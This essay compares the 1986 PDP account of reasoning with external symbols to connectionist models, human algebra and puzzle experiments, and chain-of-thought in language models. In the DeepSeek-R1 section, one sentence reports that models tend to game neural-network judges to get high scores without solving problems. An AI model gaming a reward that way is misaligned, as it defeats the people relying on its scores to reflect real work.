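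They then gave the network 100 sums with longer numbers than any it had trained on, and it missed 10% of them. After a little more training on some of the longer sums, it missed fewer than 1% on further tests. This is better evidence of a learned procedure than Bechtel's results, because the network had to repeat its cycle more times than it ever had in training. The problem was simpler, though, since the next step in column addition depends only on the current column and the carry, whereas the logic network had to keep track of a goal.

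Both designs learned the task. Cottrell and Tsung then changed the order of the steps, so that the network had to move to the next column before signalling the carry from the last one. Jordan's design failed because sums with and without a carry could leave identical records. In base 4, for example, the network writes 2 and moves on whether it has added 3 and 3, which make 12, or 0 and 2. Elman's design learned the new order because its hidden units kept a trace of the old column, though learning took about twice as long.

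Cottrell and Tsung point out that a network that remembers only its outputs cannot remember anything about its input that its outputs don't reflect. Under the 1986 proposal, a person therefore has to write down whatever they will need later or keep it in their head. The school method handles this by having children write the carry before they move on. A network with Elman's design keeps track of the carry in its own activity, which is internalisation on a small scale. The researchers found that just after the network moved to a new column, the activity of its hidden units differed clearly depending on whether there had been a carry.

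The networks needed long training to remember even a carry, which is a single yes-or-no fact. Cottrell and Tsung concluded that networks of this kind can learn sequences, loops and choices between two actions, but doubted that they could nest loops deeply. Long multiplication needs one loop inside another, because each digit of the lower number must be multiplied by every digit of the upper one.

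### How a network could follow a rule it has just heard

Bechtel's network needed hundreds of rounds of training to learn its patterns, but a student can hear a rule of logic once and slowly apply it a minute later. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, explains this difference by dividing the mind into a conscious rule interpreter and an intuitive processor.

The conscious rule interpreter follows instructions stated in words, such as a law, a textbook method or the procedure for long multiplication. Knowledge in this form is very useful to a culture because many people can access it and check one another's results, and beginners can use it before they have any experience. The intuitive processor does nearly everything else, including perception, fluent speech, practised movement and the quick judgements of experts. Researchers in Newell and Simon's tradition supposed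 that it follows rules too, but unconsciously. Smolensky, who wrote the 1986 proposal with three others, thinks it is a network whose units stand for features finer than any word, so rules stated in ordinary concepts describe it only approximately.

Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, describes how the intuitive network could interpret rules itself, without a separate machine. The network stores each verbal rule as a pattern of activity. Suppose one rule is "if a column adds up to more than nine, carry one". When the person sees such a column, the first half of the rule becomes active, and the network completes the pattern by recalling the second half. It then interprets the recalled instruction as if a teacher had just spoken it, and carries it out. This changes the situation, which brings up another rule, and the cycle repeats.

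On this account, following rules is slow and serial because a person can understand and obey only one instruction at a time. Each time the person applies the rules, the network's weights adjust, until it can go straight from the column to the right action before the person has time to recall the rule. The rules needn't be in words. A pianist who has memorised a tune can treat the notes as instructions. As in the 1986 account, the network at first relies on symbols that people share and can eventually work without them.

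The explanation requires a network that can already understand sentences and act on them, an ability Smolensky assumes networks will have. Noelle and Cottrell (1995), in *A Connectionist Model Of Instruction Following*, took a step in that direction with a network designed to learn by being told. It responded to instructions through rapid changes in its activity rather than slow changes in its weights.

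### Is this a symbol system after all?

Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that all these networks manipulate structured symbols, and so merely implement the kind of system they had in mind. Bechtel replies that only the input and output of the logic network are symbolic. The processing in between depends on weights and activity spread over 20 units, and he sees no reason to expect it to match a series of operations on symbols.

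The network's mistakes support Bechtel. If it contained the rule "from 'p or q' and 'not p', infer q", it would apply the rule whatever order the premises came in. It didn't, so it was probably not implementing that rule. But this support is limited, because the same mistakes are failures of systematicity, and a network with a perfect score would again have been open to the objection that it was merely implementing rules.

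Smolensky answers the charge differently. Smolensky agrees that a network would be a mere implementation if a program stated in ordinary concepts gave an exact account of what it does, and calls this outcome a real defeat for connectionism. But Smolensky argues that no such program exists for intuition, and that symbolic theories are related to networks roughly as classical mechanics is to quantum mechanics. Smolensky still expects the symbolic description to be quite accurate when people consciously follow rules. So the two sides are closer on step-by-step reasoning than their arguments suggest, and differ mainly over what underlies it.

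Bechtel's network also received sentences already divided into parts. For example, one unit came on only when a particular letter was the second letter of the third premise. People looking at a page have to find the parts of a sentence for themselves, and the experiment doesn't show that a network could also learn to do this.

### Four letters are not variables

The p and q in a rule of logic are variables, which can stand for any sentence. Variable binding means assigning a particular item to a variable, such as "it is raining" to p.

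Bechtel's network had separate units for A, B, C and D, and what it learned about one letter did not automatically carry over to another. Adding a letter E would require two new input units in each of the eight groups and two new output units. Those 18 units would need 360 new connections to the hidden units, and training on A to D would not have set their weights. Bechtel doubts that the network could have handled a fifth letter. The mistakes in the first test support this doubt, because they were all about letters, and carrying the right letter from one line to the next is what a variable does.

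Touretzky (1987), who built connectionist networks himself, argued in *Issues in Symbol Processing* that the networks that learned from examples were classifying or transforming patterns, and that they succeeded because researchers had simplified the tasks until that was enough. Ordinary understanding needs variables. If John goes into a restaurant where Mary works, people know at once that Mary will bring the menu and John will read it, because they have put John in the role of customer and Mary in the role of waitress. Touretzky thought progress might require networks that reimplement symbol processing, and he had helped build one.

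Robert Hadley later proposed a scale for how far a network's abilities extend, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) describe in *Connectionism and the Mind*. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words, as long as each word appears in a position where it appeared in training. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in new positions, including in sentences that contain other sentences. By this standard, Bechtel's main result shows weak systematicity at most, because the network's training included every letter in every role.

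Hadley and a colleague built a network that met the stronger standard, but they designed it to bind words to roles, and its grammar was tiny. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater tested a network that developed its own representations. Its training sentences never had "girl" or "girls" next to a possessive. Given "Mary's girls run", it correctly predicted a plural verb after "girls" and the end of the sentence after "run". A similar network trained on a different grammar failed the same test. Bechtel and Abrahamsen judged in 2002 that it was "still too early to decide" whether any of the connectionist approaches could match human systematicity.

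### Where the structured language comes from

If systematic reasoning depends on structured symbols outside the head, somebody must have created those symbols. A reviewer raised this problem with Bechtel, and Rumelhart and colleagues had admitted the same problem about notations. It is more serious for Bechtel because he relies on natural language as well as arithmetic and logic, and people can't have borrowed the structure of every language from an earlier one.

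Bechtel suggests that once creatures can use single symbols to refer to things, they can put two or three together. The result is often ambiguous, since "girl", "John" and "love" don't settle who loves whom. But people produce words one after another, so they can use the order to show who does what, and they can also mark words with endings. Communities then keep the methods that work. On this account, the individual only needs to be able to produce symbols and respond to them.

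The sketch is plausible as far as it goes, but Bechtel tested no part of it, and the networks here all learned from problems that people had already put into a notation. Fodor and Pylyshyn had warned that a theory of minds without language must not make the later arrival of language a miracle, and Bechtel meant his gradual story to avoid that. But speakers who use word order in this way must already be able to tell John's loving the girl from the girl's loving John, and they can't have got that ability from the notation.

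## Do people reason by looking at symbols and moving them?

The 1986 proposal was a claim about people, and psychologists can test it. If people do algebra by settling on an interpretation of the marks in front of them, then visual features of the marks that have no mathematical meaning should still affect their algebra.

### Spacing and the order of operations

Multiplication comes before addition, so 5 + 2 × 6 is 17 and not 42, however the symbols are spaced. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested whether spacing affects people anyway. They showed 51 undergraduates 240 equations and asked whether the two sides had to be equal. The instructions reminded the students of the order of operations, and a tick or cross followed every answer. This is one of the equations with two kinds of spacing:

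```
helpful:     h  +  q*t  +  n   =   h  +  t*q  +  n
misleading:  h+q  *  t+n   =   h+t  *  q+n
```

The equation is valid because q × t equals t × q. Someone who added first would compare (h + q) × (t + n) with (h + t) × (q + n) and wrongly reject it. Adding first gave the wrong answer for half of the equations and made no difference for the other half, which served as a control. If odd spacing only made symbols harder to read or keep track of, it should have hurt performance on both halves.

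The researchers analysed results from 44 students, leaving out seven who had scored below 60% on normally spaced equations. In the control equations, accuracy was 2 percentage points higher with helpful spacing than with misleading spacing. Where the order of operations mattered, the gap was 38.7 points, with accuracy falling from 93.7% to about 55%. Although guessing would give 50%, the students can't have been guessing, because they still got about 93% of the misleadingly spaced control equations right. Nearly half the time, they were probably doing the algebra properly on the wrong groups of symbols.

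The gap shrank with practice but was still 14 points at the end of the experiment. Some students realised that the spacing was affecting them, but it continued to do so.

Three more experiments left the spacing alone and suggested groups in other ways. The table shows how many people were more accurate when the suggested groups matched the order of operations, counting only equations where that order mattered:

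| What suggested the groups | More accurate with matching groups | Less accurate | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 43 | 1 | 0 |
| Ovals around some of the symbols | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Terms of similar shape, such as (8/m) and (2/q) | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Letters next to each other in the alphabet | 36 | 14 | 15 |

The alphabet result is the most surprising. People did slightly better on a + p × q + z, where letters next to each other in the alphabet are multiplied, than on r + s × b + c, where they are added. The effect was much smaller than that of spacing, but it is hard to explain as a misreading. Nobody would mistake alphabetical neighbours for a kind of bracket, as students might have done with tight spacing or an oval.

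Most later studies found the spacing effect again, though not always in the same form. Harrison, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Spacing Out! Manipulating Spatial Features in Mathematical Expressions Affects Performance*, found it in school pupils doing homework. Obidziński, Sroka and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Biases in Arithmetic*, gave 201 adults problems such as 3 × 4 + 8 with four possible answers. After setting other factors aside, they found that spacing accounted for about 10% of the variation in accuracy and 29% in speed. When they removed 25 people who had scored below 25% in at least one condition, the effect on accuracy disappeared, while the effect on speed grew to 42%.

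The people they removed may be the most informative. With four options, a score below 25% is worse than guessing, so these people were probably choosing the answer that comes from adding first. The preprint, *Spatial biases in arithmetic*, describes a subgroup that was very accurate when the spacing was helpful and nearly always wrong when it was misleading. So in this study spacing slowed most people down but caused errors mainly in a minority, whereas in 2007 it lowered nearly everyone's accuracy. This may be partly because the wide gaps were about eight times as wide as the narrow ones in 2007 but two and a half times as wide in 2025.

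In an online experiment by Closser, Botelho and Chan, 174 undergraduates were no more accurate with helpful spacing, and were slower on average. The researchers re-examined the results in *Exploring the Impact of Symbol Spacing and Problem Sequencing on Arithmetic Performance*. They suspect that students who had just ignored misleading spacing went on to ignore helpful spacing in the next problem. This may partly explain the result, but Landy and Goldstone also mixed their equations at random and found a large effect. The spacing effect is well supported overall, and its size seems to depend a good deal on the task.

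### Does perception do part of the mathematics?

On the traditional view, the eye identifies the symbols and their order, and the mind then applies rules to an internal copy of them. The copy leaves out the spacing, so spacing could make a symbol hard to read, but it shouldn't change which symbols a person multiplies. A defender of this view can say that the students knew the rule but made mistakes under pressure.

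Landy, Allen and Zednik (2014), in *A perceptual account of symbolic reasoning*, reply that the process behind the mistakes also explains the successes. Ordinary notation puts multiplied symbols close together, as in xy + z. A person who sees xy as a unit will multiply first without recalling any rule. The 2007 results fit this, because accuracy was higher with helpful spacing than with normal spacing. If unusual spacing had only been a distraction, both helpful and unhelpful spacing should have lowered accuracy.

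They distinguish "translational" accounts, in which perception only delivers the problem to the process that solves it, from "constitutive" accounts, in which perception does some of the solving. They defend a constitutive account, in which people do much of their algebra and logic by grouping symbols, noticing symmetries and tracking things that move. When the symbols on the page aren't enough, people imagine symbols and manipulate those. This account is close to the 1986 proposal, but more specific about which patterns people complete.

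Some of their best evidence comes from common mistakes. Students learn that aⁿ × aᵐ = aⁿ⁺ᵐ, and many go on to write the similar-looking but false aⁿ + aᵐ = aⁿ⁺ᵐ. David Kirshner and Thomas Awtry found that students could avoid the mistake if they learned the rules in a notation where the two equations no longer looked alike. Another experiment used equations such as x + b = y − m, in which students often think of b as moving across the equals sign and changing its sign. People with training in calculus found such equations easier when dots in the background drifted in the same direction as b.

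Landy and colleagues concede that this evidence isn't enough to overturn the traditional view completely, that people sometimes follow rules consciously, and that people don't always depend on notation. Some animals have eyesight much like ours and live among human symbols without learning much mathematics, so perception alone can't be enough to learn it. The experiments also all tested people who already knew algebra, so they can show that perception is involved in working with symbols but not where that ability came from.

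### Rules built into cups

The 1986 proposal also says that people make problems easier by arranging the world so that they can see what to do. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested something like this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three objects of different sizes between three places. Their version had three rules:

1. Move one object at a time.
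2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest object in a place.

Eighteen undergraduates each solved three versions of the puzzle in random order. In one, the objects were oranges on plates, and the students had to remember all three rules. Another used rings on poles, where the students didn't have to remember the third rule because the largest ring was always on top. The third version used full cups of coffee. Setting a small cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee, and nobody could move a cup with another on top of it, so the students had to remember only the first rule.

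The possible positions and legal moves were the same in every version, and the shortest solution always took seven moves. Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment:

| Version | Rules to remember | Time | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 seconds | 19.7 | 1.4 |
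| Rings | 2 | 83.0 seconds | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee cups | 1 | 53.9 seconds | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The students took about 2.4 times as long with oranges as with coffee. There were only 18 students. The difference between oranges and coffee was statistically reliable on all three measures, but the difference between rings and coffee was not reliable on any. Every error broke a rule that the students had to remember.

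A comparison between two larger groups supports the same conclusion. Twenty-four students who had memorised all three rules took 21.5 seconds for each move in the shortest solution. Another 24, who used coffee cups with the second and third rules built in, took 9.0 seconds and made no errors.

The obvious explanation is that students with fewer rules to remember can use more of their memory for planning. Newell and Simon could accept that as easily as the PDP group could, but two other findings are more telling. First, the better strategy is to get the smallest object to its final place first, and students did this in 16 of 18 games with coffee, but in only 11 with oranges and 10 with rings. The cups may therefore have helped them see a good plan as well as reminding them of the rules. Second, few students could state the rules built into the objects when Zhang and Norman asked them afterwards.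 The students had obeyed those rules without having them in mind as statements, which is roughly how the PDP group thought in 1986 that people follow many of the rules of arithmetic.

But the coffee cups the students moved weren't symbols, because they stood for nothing else, much like the pieces in the 1986 tic-tac-toe model. The experiment shows that well-arranged objects can replace part of the reasoning in a task, but it doesn't show that marks on paper work in the same way. The spacing experiments make that plausible.

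### Chimpanzees with tokens

The chimpanzee experiments come closer to the idea that imagined symbols can replace real ones. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, used a task in which the animal sees a pair of objects and has to choose another pair related in the same way. If the first pair is two identical cups, the right choice might be two identical shoes rather than a lock and a ball. The shoes look nothing like the cups, so the animal has to match the pairs by the relation they share, which is that the two objects in each pair are the same.

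*The role of cultural practices in the emergence of modern human intelligence* (Hutchins, 2008) describes an experiment with four adult chimpanzees that had already learned to choose a heart-shaped token for a pair of identical objects and a diagonal one for a pair of different objects. All four succeeded at the matching task, and the three with no language training did so from the first trials. The experimenters rewarded every choice, right or wrong, so the rewards couldn't have taught the animals the answers. A juvenile with neither token nor language training failed.

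No tokens were present during the matching task. Thompson and colleagues suggested that the chimpanzees imagined the token for each pair and then matched the imagined tokens. That would be internalisation much like that described in 1986, but in an animal without language. Christie and Gentner (2014) also take the result as evidence that symbol systems help with matching relations.

Hutchins thinks the imagined tokens are unnecessary. To learn which token to choose, a chimpanzee first had to learn to look at a pair and notice whether its members were the same. Noticing sameness presumably feels different from noticing difference, so the animal could compare those two experiences directly. Thompson's explanation also needs this step, because the chimpanzee has to notice the relation before it can imagine the right token. Hutchins's explanation is therefore simpler, but he admits that the process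 he describes is just as hidden as imagining tokens. He thinks the tokens still mattered, because they trained the animals' attention.

Studies of monkeys give Hutchins some support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* reports that Joël Fagot and Thompson himself later found baboons that could match relations without language training. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, found the ability in capuchins. Tokens may still speed up learning, since Christie and Gentner note that chimpanzees with symbol training passed in as few as 32 trials. But we can't tell from the 1997 experiment what the tokens did, because it included only five chimpanzees, and the only untrained one was also the youngest.

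### Reasoning without words

Several findings seem to count against the 1986 proposal because they show people reasoning without language. Some are evidence against a role for any external symbols, while others are evidence only against a role for words.

Infants are the hardest case for the proposal. In *Precursors of Logical Reasoning in Preverbal Human Infants* (2018), Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed children of 12 and 19 months two objects with identical tops. A cup then scooped up one object behind a screen, leaving only its top visible. When the infants saw which object remained, they could work out which was in the cup, and they looked longer if the cup was later shown to hold the wrong one. The inference has the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". Infants have no notation to look at or imagine, so this result counts against the idea that reasoning depends on external symbols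 of any kind.

The infants may have tracked two objects and updated their expectation without using anything that stands for "or" or "not", in which case the finding counts for less. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found in 2016 that children of two and a half failed a harder search task with the same logical form, while three-year-olds passed. The inference also takes only one step, whereas the 1986 account relies on external symbols to explain long chains of steps, and no experiment has shown infants carrying out such a chain.

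Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do mathematics. This is evidence against the view that algebra depends on inner speech or borrows its structure from the grammar of sentences. *Agrammatic but Numerate*, a 2005 paper by Rosemary Varley and colleagues, describes three men who could no longer reliably use word order to tell who did what to whom in a sentence. They could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and work out sums with brackets. Two years later, Nicolai Klessinger, Marcin Szczerbinski and Varley described a man with severe aphasia who could still simplify algebraic expressions. These cases aren't evidence against reasoning with written symbols, because the men were looking at written mathematics. Their success is what the 1986 proposal would predict if notation can work without words. The men had also learned mathematics before their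 injuries, when they still had language, so the cases don't show that anyone could learn it without language.

Brain imaging supports a similar conclusion. In 2012, Martin Monti, Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson asked people in a scanner whether pairs of sentences meant the same and whether pairs of algebraic expressions were equivalent. The sentences engaged the brain's language areas much more than the algebra did. Again, this separates mathematics from words but doesn't show that it is independent of notation, because the people were reading algebra. Landy and colleagues cite imaging by Masaki Maruyama and others as evidence that the visual cortex quickly works out the structure of such expressions, which fits the perceptual account.

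In 2016, Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene reported that professional mathematicians judging spoken statements about advanced mathematics used brain areas largely separate from those for language. This shows that experts can do some mathematics without a page in front of them, though they may have needed years of working on paper first. The 1986 authors also expected practised people to manage without paper.

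The human evidence supports the claim that people use perception in formal reasoning. They use the visual grouping of symbols when they do algebra, and they reason better when the objects in front of them rule out wrong moves. The evidence doesn't establish whether all formal reasoning derives from practice with external symbols. The infant results suggest that some simple logic develops before such practice, and the experiments on adults can't answer the question because every participant had already been to school.

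## How closely does chain of thought match the 1986 arrangement?

A language model that writes out a calculation goes through much the same write-and-read loop as the person in the 1986 proposal. The loop is a hypothesis about people, but engineers built it into language models and can inspect it there. The match is less obvious for the rest of the proposal, which requires perception, action and a world outside the network.

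### Writing one token at a time

Suppose somebody asks a model for 47 × 36 and it writes this:

```
7 × 6 = 42, carry 4
4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 4 = 28, so 47 × 6 = 282
47 × 30 = 1410
282 + 1410 = 1692
```

The model generates each token in a separate forward pass over the question and everything written so far, then adds that token to the input for the next pass. The table shows six of these passes, with each number counted as one token for simplicity.

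| The text so far ends with | What the network has to use | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 6 = | a multiplication fact | 42 |
| 42, carry | the first digit of 42 | 4 |
| 4 × 6 = | a multiplication fact | 24 |
| and 24 + | the carry from the line above | 4 |
| so 47 × 6 = | the 28 just written, and the 2 of 42 | 282 |
| 282 + 1410 = | the two numbers just written | 1692 |

The weights stay the same, so the passes differ only because the text has grown. When the network has to add the carry, the 4 is in its input, as it would be on a schoolchild's page.

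The network also has to work from its own mistakes. If it mistakenly writes "carry 3", it will probably write 24 + 3 = 27 on the next line, and the answer will be wrong. Bechtel's logic network did not have this problem because it always worked from corrected lines.

### Scratchpads and prompts

Large language models at first did badly at arithmetic because they had to give the answer straight away. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, left the network as it was and changed the task. They trained models on examples that had the working between the problem and the answer, and they called the space for the working a scratchpad. In their format, the working for 38 + 45 looks like this:

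```
3 8 + 4 5 , C: 0
3 + 4 , 3 C: 1
, 8 3 C: 0
0 8 3
```

Each new line drops the column the model has just added, puts the new digit in front of the answer so far, and records the carry after "C". This keeps the carry in the text, whereas Cottrell and Tsung's 1989 network had to keep it in its own activity.

The researchers trained models on sums of up to eight digits and then tested them on nine and ten. Without a scratchpad, even the largest model in this test, with a billion weights, failed completely on the longer numbers. With one, the models did better the larger they were. Scratchpads also helped with two harder tasks, working out the value of a polynomial and predicting the result of a short computer program:

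| Task | How the model learned the format | Correct without scratchpad | Correct with scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | a few examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | further training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Programs | a few examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Programs | further training | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5% figure is slightly inflated because the researchers relaxed the scoring when the model kept using the wrong variable name. Scratchpads also help only once a model has learned to write the steps correctly. On programs written by people, with only 374 to train on, the model got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without.

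Nye and colleagues suggest several reasons why scratchpads work. The model can spend longer on a harder problem, and it can look up earlier results instead of holding them all in its activity. Writing a token also forces the model to choose one symbol, such as a 6, whereas activity in a network varies by degree, so small errors can build up from step to step. Bechtel's network had no step that forced a choice, though one would have corrected nearly half of its errors in the first test.

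Models did not need special training to reason step by step in writing. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples in the prompt and let the model imitate them. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, set a record on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had extra training and a second program to check its answers. The method worked only in sufficiently large models. Other researchers found in the same year that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce written reasoning without examples.

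### Training on right answers

Worked examples show a model how people reason, which may not be the best way for the model to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried leaving them out and described the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a language model that had learned to predict text, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

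For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each preceded by its reasoning. The instructions described this reasoning as happening "in the mind", although the model wrote it as ordinary text. A program then checked the final answer against the known one or, for programming problems, ran the model's code on test cases. The model was rewarded for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as a judge because models tend to find ways to get high scores from one without solving the problem.

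The training method then compared each answer's reward, r, with the other rewards in its group:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that all the answers use the markers properly, and that four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the four correct answers more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. This is crude, because it makes good steps in failed attempts less likely and pointless steps in successful ones more likely. But training ran for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers, and over that many attempts the steps that usually help should become more likely.

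The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took its most common answer to each problem. Its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens during training, though no reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. In one example it stopped partway through an equation, wrote of an "aha moment", and started again from the beginning.

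R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. For the version it released as R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, puts the later set of examples at about 800,000, including some unrelated to reasoning.

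*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the general effect in terms of probability. Each step narrows down what is likely to come next, so the correct answer becomes more probable by the time the model reaches it. This explanation doesn't require the model to think as people do. Less is public about how the newest models work. In 2026 a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years. According to the essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, the announcement made clear that this was a general-purpose model, but the full details of how it found the counterexample are unknown.

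### Who has made the comparison

The same essay makes the most direct comparison with the 1986 proposal. It quotes the passage on external symbols and argues that this "closely approximates" how current AI systems do mathematics. In both cases, it says, a network good at patterns uses symbols as tools and gradually learns to do some of the work without them. The essay adds that the original connectionists might not agree.

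Part of the essay's evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, and a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard by writing proofs in it. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. The essay concludes that removing the strict symbolic structure improved performance. That may be right, but AI systems also improved in other ways during that year, so the comparison can't show how much the change of notation contributed.

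Two of the four people who wrote the 1986 proposal have also discussed language models. One of them, McClelland, says in *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines* that the principles of PDP now drive AI models. In an interview for the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *The Emergent Mind*, he says that human thoughts seem "a bit more structured" than those of language models, but the difference is one of degree.

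Hinton told Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that early AI researchers went wrong by starting with reasoning. He thinks it was better to start with perception and intuition, which many animals have, and add reasoning later. He also thinks a network can't become really good at predicting the next word without understanding the text. These remarks support the idea that language models are pattern completers in the PDP tradition. They are more about the network than the symbols it writes, so they give weaker support to the rest of the comparison.

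Others use language models to explain people. Edwin Hutchins, who questioned whether chimpanzees imagine tokens, spent May 2024 at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study on a project that combined three ideas. The first was to study what goes on inside a person, what goes on outside and how the two interact, all together. The second was to model the inner part with an architecture based on generative AI instead of as symbol manipulation. The third was to recognise that culture shapes both parts. Paris IAS's *Edwin Hutchins* gives the fullest description of the project. Hutchins had argued since the 1990s that a group of people with instruments, such as the crew navigating a ship, can have cognitive abilities that no member has alone. That work needed a theory of what each person's head contributes, and this project uses a generative network to provide one. Paris IAS's *Distributed cognition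 and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence*, which announces the accompanying talk, says that the combination is new, though none of the three ideas is. Both pages describe a plan and report no results.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, go further and model human decisions as "predictive pattern completion", in which the brain produces likely next symbols much as a language model does. They present this as a useful way of describing people, not as a claim about how people really work. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that a language model could be one component of a larger system, doing some of what inner speech does for people. This fits the 1986 account of inner speech.

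Some evidence counts against a close match. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1 on sentences that people find confusing, such as ones that lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. R1 wrote longer chains of thought for these than for ordinary sentences, as it might if it found the same things difficult. But it often wrote about 1,000 tokens on the ordinary sentences too, and sometimes about 3,000, repeatedly going over the same points. People don't struggle like this with simple sentences, so the researchers were sceptical that the chains resemble human thought in any deeper way.

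### Part by part

The 1986 proposal has seven parts to look for in a language model. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* compares only the main ideas, so most of the right-hand column below is an inference from how language models work.

| Part | A person, according to the 1986 proposal | A language model writing a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern completer | a network that settles | a network that runs once for each token |
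| Symbols | marks on paper, or spoken words | tokens in the text |
| Perception | looking at the page and interpreting it | turning the tokens into patterns of activity |
| Action | writing, drawing, moving things | adding a token |
| World model | a second network that predicts the results of actions | the same network, predicting text that describes results |
| Goals | a pattern of activity that joins the input | the question and any written plan, plus habits from training |
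| Source of the notation | culture, mainly through school | culture, through the training text |

The symbols match best. Hinton explained to WNYC Studios in *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that a language model converts the symbol "cat" into a large pattern of activity that captures a great deal about cats. The only property of a bare symbol is that it is the same as or different from another symbol. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing in the design or training of these models explicitly encourages them to manipulate symbols internally, yet they write text that looks like human symbolic reasoning. This is the division of labour proposed for people in 1986.

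Chain of thought matches the 1986 arrangement least closely in perception. A person has to find the digits on the page and see which ones line up, whereas a language model receives its tokens already separated and in order, much as Bechtel's network received its sentences already divided into parts.

Chain of thought matches the 1986 world model more closely than it seems to. When Nye and colleagues trained models to predict what a program would do, the models wrote down each line in the order it would run, followed by the value of each variable after that line. The model was simulating a computer without running the program on one, much as people, in the 1986 account, simulate writing on paper. Unlike the 1986 arrangement, though, it used a single network for both jobs, predicting the computer's next state the same way it chose its own next word.

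Goals were the largest gap in the 1986 mechanism, especially goals inside other goals. Hinton had worked on this problem as a student. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), he describes a network from 1973 that drew a capital I by drawing a T and then adding a stroke at the bottom. The same units handled both letters, so the network had to put the I aside while it drew the T. A short-term memory stored the pattern for the I and completed it again afterwards. A language model can do this more easily because the unfinished task can stay in the text. After working out 47 × 6, the model still has 47 × 36 in its input and can go on to the next part.

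### Learning from text people had already written

Children learn a notation from a teacher and a few hundred exercises. Language models need far more material. In the Wu Tsai interview, McClelland estimates that they learn from about 100,000 times as much language as a person meets in a lifetime. That text already contains the notation and many examples of people using it, so models learn the notation from other people, as in the 1986 account.

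R1-Zero does not seem to be an exception, even though DeepSeek gave it no worked examples during reinforcement learning. It started from a network that had learned from human text. That network scored 15.6% on a difficult competition, so it could already do some mathematics before reinforcement learning changed how it used the notation it had.

R1-Zero's chain of thought did start to depart from human usage, sometimes mixing English and Chinese. While training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly reduced performance, so the most readable notation was not quite the most effective one for the model. Mixing two existing languages is still a long way from inventing a new one.

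### A page that only grows

People can write anywhere on a page, so they can line up columns, draw one circle inside another or cross something out. But a language model working alone can usually only add tokens to the end of a single sequence.

A child doing a written sum starts on the right because each column can carry into the next. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the first digit before it has written down any of the carries. Nye and colleagues' scratchpad avoids this problem by copying the answer so far onto each line, with the new digit in front. The copying makes the text longer, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can have difficulty using long scratchpads reliably.

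Spacing also can't group symbols for a model the way it did for Landy and Goldstone's students, because a gap in plain text reaches the model, if at all, as one more token in the sequence.

The model can't erase a mistake, but it can write that the last step was wrong. When R1-Zero writes "wait," the effect is roughly like crossing out a step, except that the rejected step stays in the input and may still affect what follows.

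*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* also says that neither a chain of thought nor a scratchpad keeps several possible states of a problem open at once. Tree of Thoughts adds this by exploring several partial solutions as separate branches. Without it, a model can still describe two options one after the other, and R1-Zero learned to try alternative approaches within a single answer, but all of this work has to go into one continuous sequence of text.

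### What later steps can read

A person who looks back at a 6 on the page sees only the digit, but a language model can also use what it computed when it processed the 6. At each layer, a mechanism called attention compares the network's activity at the current token with its activity at earlier tokens, and draws most on the relevant ones. In the Edinburgh interview, Hinton describes measuring how similar two patterns of activity are as a basic operation of these networks that adds a great deal to their power.

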